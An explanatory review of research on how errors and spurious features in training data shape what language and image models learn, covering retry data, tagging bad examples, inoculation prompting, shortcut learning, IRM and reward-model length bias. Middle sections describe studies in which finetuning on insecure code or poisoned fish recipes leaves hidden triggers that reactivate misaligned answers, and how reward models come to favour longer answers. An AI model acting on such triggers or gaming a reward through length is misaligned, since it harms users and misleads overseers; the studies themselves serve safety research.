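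In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on a practical task. They trained OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to turn questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for about 9,000 examples, and the researchers inserted mistakes by naming later steps too early. When they trained all the parameters, accuracy on a public benchmark rose from 54.7% with correct steps to 58.7% at a retry rate of 0.2. At other rates between 0.1 and 0.5, accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 58.7%.

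With LoRA, the best result was 50.1%. The researchers conclude that LoRA is ineffective for learning from retry data, but they compare it with full training on correct steps. They didn't use LoRA on the correct steps alone, so LoRA may have been too weak to learn the task.

They also found that the model was less confident about the tokens just before it went back than about those just after, and took this as a sign that the model had learned to correct itself. However, the inserted mistakes were picked at random from several later steps, while the right step was always the same. A model that had learned only these proportions would probably show a similar difference in confidence.

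Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, got a much larger effect from LoRA with only 5,306 examples. Tsui's test places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then measures how often the model still reaches the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

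Across 14 models, the average blind spot was 64.5%, which Tsui attributes to finetuning data. In five ordinary finetuning datasets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that often introduce a correction. In two collections of text from reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

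Tsui finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples from one of these collections and reduced its average blind spot by 76%. On school maths problems, the blind spot fell from 0.97 to 0.35. A blind spot of 0.97 means that the model recovered from at most 3% of the errors in its own replies, and after finetuning it recovered from 36%. So the blind spot didn't shrink just because the model got worse at correcting the user, which can also lower this ratio.

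Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, so the model probably didn't learn to fix maths errors from them. It seems to have had that ability already. Without any training, adding "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across the models. A small adjustment like LoRA may be enough to make a model use an ability it has, but not to create one. This may explain why LoRA worked here and not for Ye and colleagues, whose models had seen only correct solutions.

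Tsui's test measures recovery from errors that the model didn't make. In a separate check, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors, even when Tsui presented the errors as the user's. In the remaining cases, a model may not know enough to see what is wrong. In that case, training it to say "Wait" more often wouldn't help.

### More attempts, same success rate

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model tries to correct itself and how often it succeeds. They studied activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal state while it writes. For example, they might ask the model how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. Occasionally, the model drifts off topic, writes something like "wait,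 that's not right", and returns to the question.

To test whether training could produce this behaviour, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that start off topic, admit the mistake, and then address the question properly. They masked the off-topic part and finetuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on mixtures in which 10% to 90% of the examples contained such a correction. Models trained on a higher share of corrections restarted their answers more often under steering, but the share of restarts that led to a better answer stayed about the same.

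The model may have learned the phrases without learning to correct itself. But the steering continued after the restart, which may limit how good any second attempt can be. A test on the larger Llama-3.3-70B supports the second explanation. When the researchers gave it the start of an off-topic answer and turned the steering off, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. McKenzie and colleagues note that they tried only one training recipe and never trained the model under steering.

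### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Training stage | Source of errors | Errors masked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Pretraining from scratch | Random premature steps | With and without | Accuracy up from 78% to 94% |
| Ye and colleagues | LoRA after error-free pretraining | Random premature steps | With and without | Little or no gain, losses at small ranks |
| Raczkowska and colleagues | Continued pretraining | Later steps of the same solution | – | Accuracy up from 54.7% to 58.7% |
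| Wu and colleagues | Finetuning | Imitations of finetuned models' mistakes | Yes | Under 5 points on multiplication, about 10 on Sudoku for two of three models |
| Tsui | LoRA | Text from reasoning models | – | Blind spot down 76% on errors the model didn't make |
| McKenzie and colleagues | LoRA | Off-topic openings by another model | Yes | More attempts, same success rate |

Masking doesn't explain the disagreement, because Ye and colleagues got large gains with and without it, while Wu and colleagues got small gains with it. The source of the errors can't fully explain it either. Ye and colleagues also inserted their errors, and they chose them at random, with less regard for the model's own habits than Wu and colleagues had.

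The tasks differ in how much detecting an error narrows down the correct answer. In Ye and colleagues' problems, a model that has named a premature quantity can rule it out and choose from a short list of others. A model that detects that 106,252 is the wrong sum still has to redo the addition, because almost every other number is also wrong. Sudoku is closer to the first case, since each cell of a 4 × 4 puzzle has only four possible numbers. Two of the three models gained more there.

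The number of corrections in the training data also differs. At a retry rate of 0.5, Ye and colleagues' data averaged one correction per step throughout pretraining. Wu and colleagues' finetuning run was much shorter, and its solutions contained at most four corrections each, with none in four fifths of them. More corrections might have helped Wu and colleagues' models, or might only have made them better at recognising inserted errors.

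The easiest way to narrow this down would be to run Wu and colleagues' test on Ye and colleagues' models. Ye and colleagues report final accuracy and how many times the models went back, but not how often a model corrected its own mistakes. Researchers could cut solutions off just after the model's first mistake, then count how often it goes back and how often the next step is right. If it corrects about three quarters of these mistakes, then correction alone could explain the rise from 78% to 94%. If it corrects far fewer, retry data must mainly have taught it to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

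To separate the effects of error source and training stage, researchers would need to vary both in the same model. They could build two datasets with the same number of corrections, one with inserted errors and the other with the model's own errors, which a program can find by checking each step. They would then use each dataset for both LoRA and full training, and test each of the four resulting models on its own mistakes. Running the experiment on both multiplication and Ye and colleagues' problems would also show how much the results depend on the task. Because the model's mistakes will change during training, the researchers would have to keep collecting new ones for the second dataset, which would reduce the method's efficiency advantage over reinforcement learning.

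## Does marking errors keep a model from learning them?

In retry data, the correction follows the mistake. A developer can instead attach a marker to each bad example, such as a tag, a source name or an instruction. The tutor might put a red dot at the top of every note that contains a mistake, without correcting the sum. A written warning that a statement is false is also a marker, but this section doesn't cover studies of such warnings, and results for tags may not apply to them.

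Unlike loss masking, a marker leaves the error in the data as a target, so the model still learns to write 75. But if a red dot in the prompt always accompanies the error, the model may learn to write 75 only after a dot, which is called conditioning.

### Tagging 300 errors in 1,000 documents

Suppose that 300 of a developer's 1,000 documents contain the same error. Without tags, a model that reproduces the proportions in its data makes the error 30% of the time. If the developer tags all 300, none of the 700 untagged documents contain the error. If the developer tags only 210 of them, or 70%, the error remains in 90 of the 790 untagged documents, or about 11%.

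In general, if a share $e$ of the documents are wrong and the developer tags a share $t$ of those, the error rate among unmarked documents is

$$\frac{e(1-t)}{1-et}$$

To get this rate down to 1% in the example, the developer would have to tag almost 98% of the errors. Tagging correct documents by accident matters much less than missing errors. If the developer tags 70% of the errors and also 70 of the 700 correct documents, 90 of the 720 untagged documents are wrong, which is 12.5% instead of 11%.

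These figures assume that nothing a model learns from tagged documents affects what it writes without a tag. Real models use the same parameters in both cases, so they can repeat errors in untagged text even when every wrong document in training has a tag. Errors can also be much more common on some topics than the average suggests. If the developer's checks always miss the same type of mistake, all 90 untagged errors may be about one topic, and most of the untagged documents on that topic could be wrong.

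### Good and bad tags in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of text. In one experiment, a classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and a program put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of the sentence accordingly. When generating text, the researchers started with the "good" tag.

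The tags let the model learn from the bad text without imitating it. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Deleting low-scoring documents also worked well, but in two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method tested.

The marking was almost perfectly consistent, since the researchers left the tags off only a random 1% of sentences. They also used the same classifier to grade the results, so any toxicity it couldn't recognise went uncounted in both training and testing.

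The experiment doesn't show how much toxicity carries over when the model writes without a tag, because the generated text always began with the good tag. The untagged 1% was a random sample, so it was presumably about as toxic as the data as a whole. Even a model that separated the contexts perfectly would therefore produce toxic text at roughly the ordinary rate if it started without a tag. In the example with 1,000 documents, by contrast, a missing tag indicates that a document is good.

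The model could produce bad text even with the good tag. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would produce such text, and the scores for bad text kept rising through all ten rounds. Even so, the scores for toxicity and personal information remained up to ten times lower than after ordinary pretraining.

Introducing the tags earlier in training also helped. On a task about leaking personal information, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in about the last tenth.

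### Sources that are always wrong

A source name can affect what a model learns even where the name doesn't appear. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings such as "xyz", then finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two types of document. Definitions stated which person a string stood for, and separate question-and-answer pairs gave facts about that person, such as an occupation. Each definition started with one of two tags, which acted as source names. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

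The test questions contained no tags, so they measured leakage directly. The model did slightly worse on strings that the unreliable source had defined than on strings with no definition. It had learned some of the false definitions, even though the tags were perfectly consistent and other documents contradicted those definitions.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. All the new definitions were true, but the model learned more from those with the reliable source's tag. Gradient coherence may explain this. Before this second stage, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with the gradients of questions about the same person, so learning those definitions would do more to improve the answers. The cause of this alignment is unclear.

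In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was true. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers. The tags had more influence as they became more informative. When 95% of definitions with one tag were true and 95% with the other were false, the model absorbed false definitions with the first tag more than true definitions with the second. A marker that is usually right can therefore make a model more likely to learn the errors it misses.

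### Asking for the error during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used an instruction as the marker. They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples and removed it when they tested the model. In one experiment, they finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On other questions, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French when tested without the instruction. The worked example predicts this result when every error has a tag.

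In a second experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and every example included an instruction to speak Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Conditioning alone can't explain this, because the model had no examples of how to answer without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The slope of the loss, $p_k - q_k$, could explain this. All the training answers are in Spanish, so $q$ is 1. If the instruction makes the model 99% likely to use Spanish, the slope is −0.01. Without the instruction, the probability might be 1%, which gives a slope of −0.99.

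On this account, a marker on every example keeps a model from learning a behaviour only if the marker brings out that behaviour by itself. The researchers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Instructions that described the fault or called the model malicious prevented emergent misalignment. Adding a meaningless string to every insecure example didn't prevent it, and neither did adding a sentence that mentioned writing code but not the fault.

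The same meaningless string worked as a marker in another dataset, where 6,000 insecure examples contained it and 6,000 secure examples didn't. A model trained on this data gave misaligned answers only when the string was present. Apparently, a marker doesn't need prior meaning if the data also contains clean examples without it.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work by Wichers and colleagues in which instructions worked better as markers when they brought out the behaviour more strongly. Such instructions can be hard to find. In the paper's own tests with harmful advice, instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests.

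The choice of instruction also determines which learned behaviors appear without it. After training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on every example, Tan and colleagues' models very rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions, but they still consistently wrote insecure code without the instruction. The difference may arise because the instruction described malice and not faulty code.

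### What clean examples add

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured leakage for six unwanted behaviours, including flattery, writing in capitals and dangerous medical advice. For each, 95% of the training examples showed both the unwanted behaviour and a wanted one, and the other 5% showed only the wanted one. They then scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 100 under six types of prompt that didn't ask for it. The table gives averages over the six behaviours.

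| Training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Instruction on every example | 53 |
| Clean 5% with a neutral prompt instead | 43 |
| Clean 5% with many different prompts | 35 |
| Clean 5% with many different prompts, repeated to fill 25% of training | 22 |
| Clean examples only | 16 |

Models that had never trained on a bad example still averaged 16, because some of them had the behaviour to begin with, so a score above zero isn't always leakage. The ordinary method leaked a great deal compared with that baseline, scoring 79 for harmful financial advice. Giving a few clean examples a neutral prompt instead of the instruction reduced leakage on average, but for poetic style it raised the score from 20 to 30.

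The researchers also tested a version of partial tagging. They took the set-up that scored 22 and replaced some of the clean responses with bad ones that appeared without the instruction.

| Bad examples among the unmarked ones | Leakage score | Score expected in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | – |
| 5% | 29.7 | 25.6 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 53.9 |

The last column is a rough estimate of what a learner with perfectly separate contexts would score. It uses a score of 85 for a model that always shows the behaviour, about what models reached after training only on bad examples with no instruction. The measured scores are higher than the estimates in every row. With 5% bad examples, leakage rose by about 7 points, while simple proportion would give about 3. The worked example's 11% may therefore be too optimistic for a real model.

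Marking clean examples as bad did little harm, as the worked example suggests. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced half of the bad responses under the instruction with clean ones, leakage fell slightly, to 20.1. If a developer is unsure whether an example is clean, marking it is safer. However, the researchers chose the wrongly sorted examples at random, and they note that a real classifier might keep missing the same subtle cases.

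### Prompts that resemble the marker

A marked behaviour can also come back when a prompt resembles the marker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that harmless system prompts could trigger misaligned answers if they were similar in form to the training instruction, even if they meant the opposite. Misalignment was lower but didn't disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included written-out reasoning.

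*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a special "quarantine" token as the marker. Without the token, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on questions similar to its training data and 0.17 on others. A prompt that mentioned the token raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.37. Negating the prompt, or replacing the token with an English synonym, often still led to misaligned answers, though the effect varied widely between training runs.

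A topic in the training data can act as a marker, even if no developer added one. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish, so fish was a perfectly consistent marker for poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

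Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat produced a larger effect. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. A test that uses only ordinary questions would miss almost all of this misalignment.

The prompts that will have this effect may be hard to guess. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced in the model before it answered. The closer this state was to the one in marked training, the more strongly the behaviour returned. Similarity of internal state predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning, so a developer who looks only for prompts that read like the marker could miss some triggers. The evidence is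 correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

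## If several features are equally consistent, which one is learned?

In the recipe experiment, every poisoned dish contained fish, so at least two rules fitted the training data equally well. The model could have learned to poison fish dishes, or to misbehave whenever fish came up. Its answers about a fishing trip suggest it learned something closer to the second.

The tutor's notes can have the same problem. Suppose they contain only correct sums in which the units add up to ten or more, such as 38 + 47 = 85, 56 + 27 = 83 and 29 + 45 = 74. One rule that fits all of them is to carry 1 when the units reach ten. Another is to add an extra ten every time. The two rules give different answers only when the units add up to less than ten. For 32 + 41, the first gives 73 and the second gives 83. Since both rules fit the notes, we can't predict from consistency alone which one a student will learn.

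### Stars in the corners

This problem is usually called shortcut learning, after Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues' 2020 paper *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. It relies on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and shape. A test on held-out pictures from the same collection would have missed the problem, because the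 stars and moons would have been in the same corners as in training.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could then guess whether the patient had pneumonia from how common it was at that hospital.

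### Red and green digits

A spurious feature can also be a better predictor than the intended one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Coloured MNIST to study this case in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a random 25% of the labels, then coloured the training images red or green so that colour usually matched the final label. The two training sets differ in how often colour matches the label, and in the test set it usually doesn't match.

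| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit's shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

If the training sets are equally large, colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled data. The most accurate rule for that data is to follow colour even when shape disagrees, because colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 21% of all images, while the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 11%.

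A network trained in the ordinary way learned roughly this rule. It scored 87.4% on the training sets, slightly above the rule's 85%, so it had probably memorised some images. It scored 17.1% on the test set, above the rule's 10%, so shape must have had some influence. A network that saw only grey images scored about 73% on both the training and test sets.

"Consistent" can mean that a feature agrees with the label more often overall, as colour does here, or that it agrees equally often in both training sets, as shape does. Ordinary training responds to the first kind of consistency because it averages the loss over all the examples, regardless of which set each one came from.

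The random label errors give colour its advantage, since shape would predict the label perfectly without them. The colours follow the final labels, errors included, so colour becomes the better predictor once more than 15% of the labels are wrong. Random errors largely cancel out when the model has only one pattern to learn, but when there is also a spurious pattern, they can make the intended one the worse predictor.

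### One simple feature against 49 complex ones

When two features predict the label equally well, networks often learn the simpler one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs only one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in seven bands needs several.

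In one experiment, four standard image networks learned to distinguish two classes of images. Images in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and images in the other had a 1 above a truck. All four networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Replacing the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying the vehicles alone, so it could have learned to use them.

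Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. In a second dataset, it predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of 49 complex features predicted it perfectly. Small networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Networks trained with the simple feature added reached only about 95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers randomised that feature. In a similar dataset where every feature predicted the label perfectly, networks relied on the one simple feature rather than the 249 complex ones.

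Gradient coherence is a likely explanation. In a feature with three bands, one class lies in the middle band and the other in the two outer bands. Early in training, examples in the left and right bands push the weight for this feature in opposite directions, so their gradients largely cancel. But all the examples push the weight for the simple feature in the same direction. Shah and colleagues proved that, on a dataset like this, a network with one hidden layer ends up relying almost entirely on the simple feature.

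In the tutor's notes, adding an extra ten every time is simpler than checking whether the units reach ten, so a simplicity bias would favour the wrong rule. The strength of this bias in ordinary data is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence for an extreme bias came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define.

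### Predictive features and available ones

A network might find a feature easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability depends on things like the feature's size in an image.

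The researchers hid two features in lists of 100 numbers and controlled the strength of each one. The intended feature was right 90% of the time throughout. When the spurious feature was equally predictive but stronger, networks preferred it. If it was strong enough, they could prefer it even when it was less predictive. For example, when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, though that classifier also makes some use of the less predictive feature. The bias grew with the number of layers, and linear models had very little of it.

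The researchers also derived a rule for how the two properties trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the spurious feature $s$ than to the intended feature $c$ if

$$a_s\mu_s > a_c\mu_c$$

Here $a$ is a feature's strength, and $\mu$ is the distance, in standard deviations, from each class's average to the midpoint between the classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04, so the second would need to be only about 1.24 times as strong to have more influence. This threshold may not hold exactly for real networks, because the derivation uses several approximations and predicts only which feature has more influence, not by how much.

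Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The task was to identify the type of bird, which predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background did not match fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour helped the networks use the bird, so a developer can weaken a shortcut without correcting any labels.

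More recent work supports the idea of availability but shows that it is hard to measure separately from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when the researchers made the spurious feature more predictive. The measure also failed when a dataset contained several shortcuts, because it missed the ones the network learned later.

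Language models also learn shortcuts. Murray and colleagues' finetuned models learned to rely on a question's format, though the results don't show whether they did so because the format was more predictive or more available.

### Making the training sets agree

If a spurious feature predicts the label better in some parts of the data than in others, a training method can use the difference to detect it. Researchers call these parts environments. They might be data from different hospitals, data from different groups of annotators or, in Coloured MNIST, the two training sets.

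Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on Coloured MNIST, looks for features that support the same best prediction in every environment. The practical version minimises

$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

where $R^e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the model's score for an input, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The multiplier $w$ stays at 1. The penalty measures whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in an environment, which would mean that the model is too cautious or too confident there.

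Suppose a model uses only colour and gives the matching label a probability of 0.85, the best value for the pooled data. This corresponds to a score of $\log(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is the score multiplied by the difference between the model's probability and the true share. In the two training sets, this gives

$$1.73 \times (0.85-0.80) \approx +0.087 \qquad 1.73 \times (0.85-0.90) \approx -0.087$$

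The two slopes average to zero, so ordinary training does not change the model's confidence in colour. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, so they no longer cancel. A model that uses only shape can give its answer a probability of 0.75 in both sets, which makes both slopes zero.

With IRM, the network scored 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set. Its training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than with ordinary training, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. The best possible rule that ignores colour would score 75% on both.

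*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* uses an AND-mask, which updates a parameter only if its gradient has the same sign in enough environments. With ten environments and an agreement threshold of 0.6, at least eight must have the same sign. If the gradients are random, the squared length of their ordinary average is inversely proportional to the number of environments, while that of the masked gradient shrinks exponentially as environments are added.

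The researchers tested the mask on data with a complicated pattern that all environments shared and a simple shortcut that differed between them. Of the methods they compared, including IRM and several common ways of reducing overfitting, only the mask reached perfect test accuracy. They also treated each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, as its own environment and shuffled 25% of the labels. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels. The masked network mostly classified the mislabelled images correctly, and its test accuracy kept improving slowly.

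The mask needs environments that push the model's weights in different directions, and the environments in Coloured MNIST mostly don't. In a simple model with one weight for colour and one for shape, both environments would at first push the colour weight up. They would start to push it in opposite directions only when it reached the level that fits the first environment, where colour is right 80% of the time. By then colour would already count for more than shape, so the model would still follow colour when the two features indicated different labels.

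### The case for ordinary training

Soon after IRM appeared, two of its creators published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which cast doubt on this whole family of methods. They pointed out that researchers often didn't explain how they had chosen their training settings. Some might have used the test data, which would make a method look better than it is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets, gave each method the same number of attempts to find good settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

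They concluded that well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. On four of the datasets, it also beat the best published results they found.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Tuned ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The table somewhat overstates the case because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used smaller networks. The comparison between the nine methods is fairer because they all used the same networks. *ERM++* (2023) later found that ordinary training, with further tuning, beat all the recent methods it was compared with on the same benchmark, although the tuning also worked well in combination with some of those methods.

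One reply is that the benchmark rarely tests the problem IRM was meant to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that Coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the link between image and label differs across environments. In the others, the style of the pictures changes, but a dog is labelled a dog in both photos and sketches. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well in such cases. If some rule makes no mistakes in any environment, a network that minimises its training errors across many environments has a good chance of finding it.

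This reply supports IRM's goal more than the method itself, which is unreliable even on data designed for it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM often failed on variants of Coloured MNIST where colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two ways of dividing another coloured version of MNIST into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training either way, while removing the colour worked perfectly. If a developer already knows which feature is spurious, removing it from the data is the safer choice.

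### How noisy judgements teach a preference for length

Preference data can reproduce the Coloured MNIST problem in language models. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers that people chose. Judging quality is hard, so their choices contain many random errors. If people also slightly prefer longer answers, length competes with quality as a feature and is much easier to detect.

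A common reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Suppose each pair has a better answer and a longer answer, which are the same answer in half of the pairs, and that being better and being longer each add a fixed amount to an answer's score. The table covers three invented groups of raters. The last two groups lean towards length equally strongly, adding 0.97 to the longer answer's score.

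| Raters | Choose the better answer when it is longer | Choose the better answer when it is shorter | Higher score when quality and length conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, no lean towards length | 68% | 68% | Better answer |
| Accurate, lean towards length | 98% | 88% | Better answer |
| Noisy, lean towards length | 85% | 45% | Longer answer |

The noisy raters in the last row choose the better answer in 65% of all pairs. But when the better answer is shorter, they choose the longer one 55% of the time, so a reward model that fits their choices scores the longer answer higher in every such pair. A small majority in the data becomes a fixed rule, as it does with greedy decoding. In this example, this happens only when the raters are both noisy and biased toward longer answers.

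A reward model can estimate length from almost any text, but it may not be able to tell whether a proof is correct. It would then learn less about quality than the raters' choices reveal, and rely more on length. Reinforcement learning could further amplify the preference for length, because making an answer longer is usually easier than making it better.

The same reasoning applies to headings, bullet points and other formatting if raters tend to prefer them. The size of the effect in real preference data depends on how noisy the judgements are and how strongly they favour length or format, so the table shows only how such a preference can prevail. Wilson and colleagues' flipped rewards show that errors linked to length can do far more damage than the same number of random errors.

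Dividing the raters into environments helps only if some groups favour longer answers more than others do. If every group favours them equally, length predicts the raters' choices as consistently as quality does, and IRM would not reject it. A developer can instead collect comparisons between answers of similar length. The reward model subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so the bonus for length nearly cancels.

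### Pointing at the beak

Another option is to tell the model which part of the input matters. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained small image networks on labels and masks that highlighted the reason for each label. In one task, the networks had to distinguish two species of blue bird that look almost identical apart from beak size, so the masks highlighted the beaks.

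Their method alternates between two steps. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the label. The second feeds the network a copy of the image with everything outside the mask removed, then adjusts an extra layer so that the network's internal features for the full image become more like those for the masked copy. Keeping the steps separate is meant to prevent the two goals from pulling the same parameters in opposite directions.

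Tao and Shokri trained networks on simple drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, and cats, with round heads. To check what the networks had learned, they removed the bodies and tested the networks on triangles and circles alone. The table gives average accuracy over 30 networks trained on equal numbers of foxes and cats.

| Training images | Labels only | Labels and masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 77.2% |
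| 100 | 62.3% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 91.6% |

The masks also made the networks more alike. With 50 training images, pairs of networks trained only on labels agreed on 56% of test images, which suggests they had found different rules. Pairs trained with masks agreed on 93%. When the researchers added a small square whose position revealed the label, the networks trained with masks again did best on clean images.

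Explanations cost more than labels. Tao and Shokri cite prices of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box around part of it. Doing both would cost four times as much as labelling alone, so explanations save money if they reduce the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. They report reductions by a factor of three to ten. They also tried explaining only the rarer class, which is cheaper and still usually helped.

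The method doesn't guarantee that a network uses only the highlighted feature. The researchers tested it on two-class tasks and networks with at most three convolutional layers, and left language models to future work. They propose highlighting the important words in a prompt, which differs from training a model to write an explanation.

The tutor's notes could point to the right rule in a similar way. In "38 + 47 = 85, because 8 and 7 make 15", the tutor could highlight the 8 and the 7, which determine whether there is anything to carry. A few sums with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 41 = 73, would also rule out adding an extra ten every time. But if such sums were very rare, a student could still learn to add the extra ten by default and memorise the exceptions.

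## Is what varies ignored, or stored?

A student that adds an extra ten by default and memorises the exceptions has not ignored them. The second half of the popular claim is that models ignore whatever varies. If so, a stray correction to 84 in one pupil's note should have no effect on the model.

### Labels with nothing in common

The most extreme test uses data in which the answers follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned each CIFAR-10 training image one of the dataset's ten labels, so a picture of a cat might be labeled a truck. A network that learned only consistent patterns would have stayed near 10% accuracy, even on the training images.

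| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Inception (small version) | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network can therefore learn a general pattern and memorise exceptions to it in the same training run. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the result means only that the design of deep networks doesn't by itself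 explain why they generalise, not that they can't.

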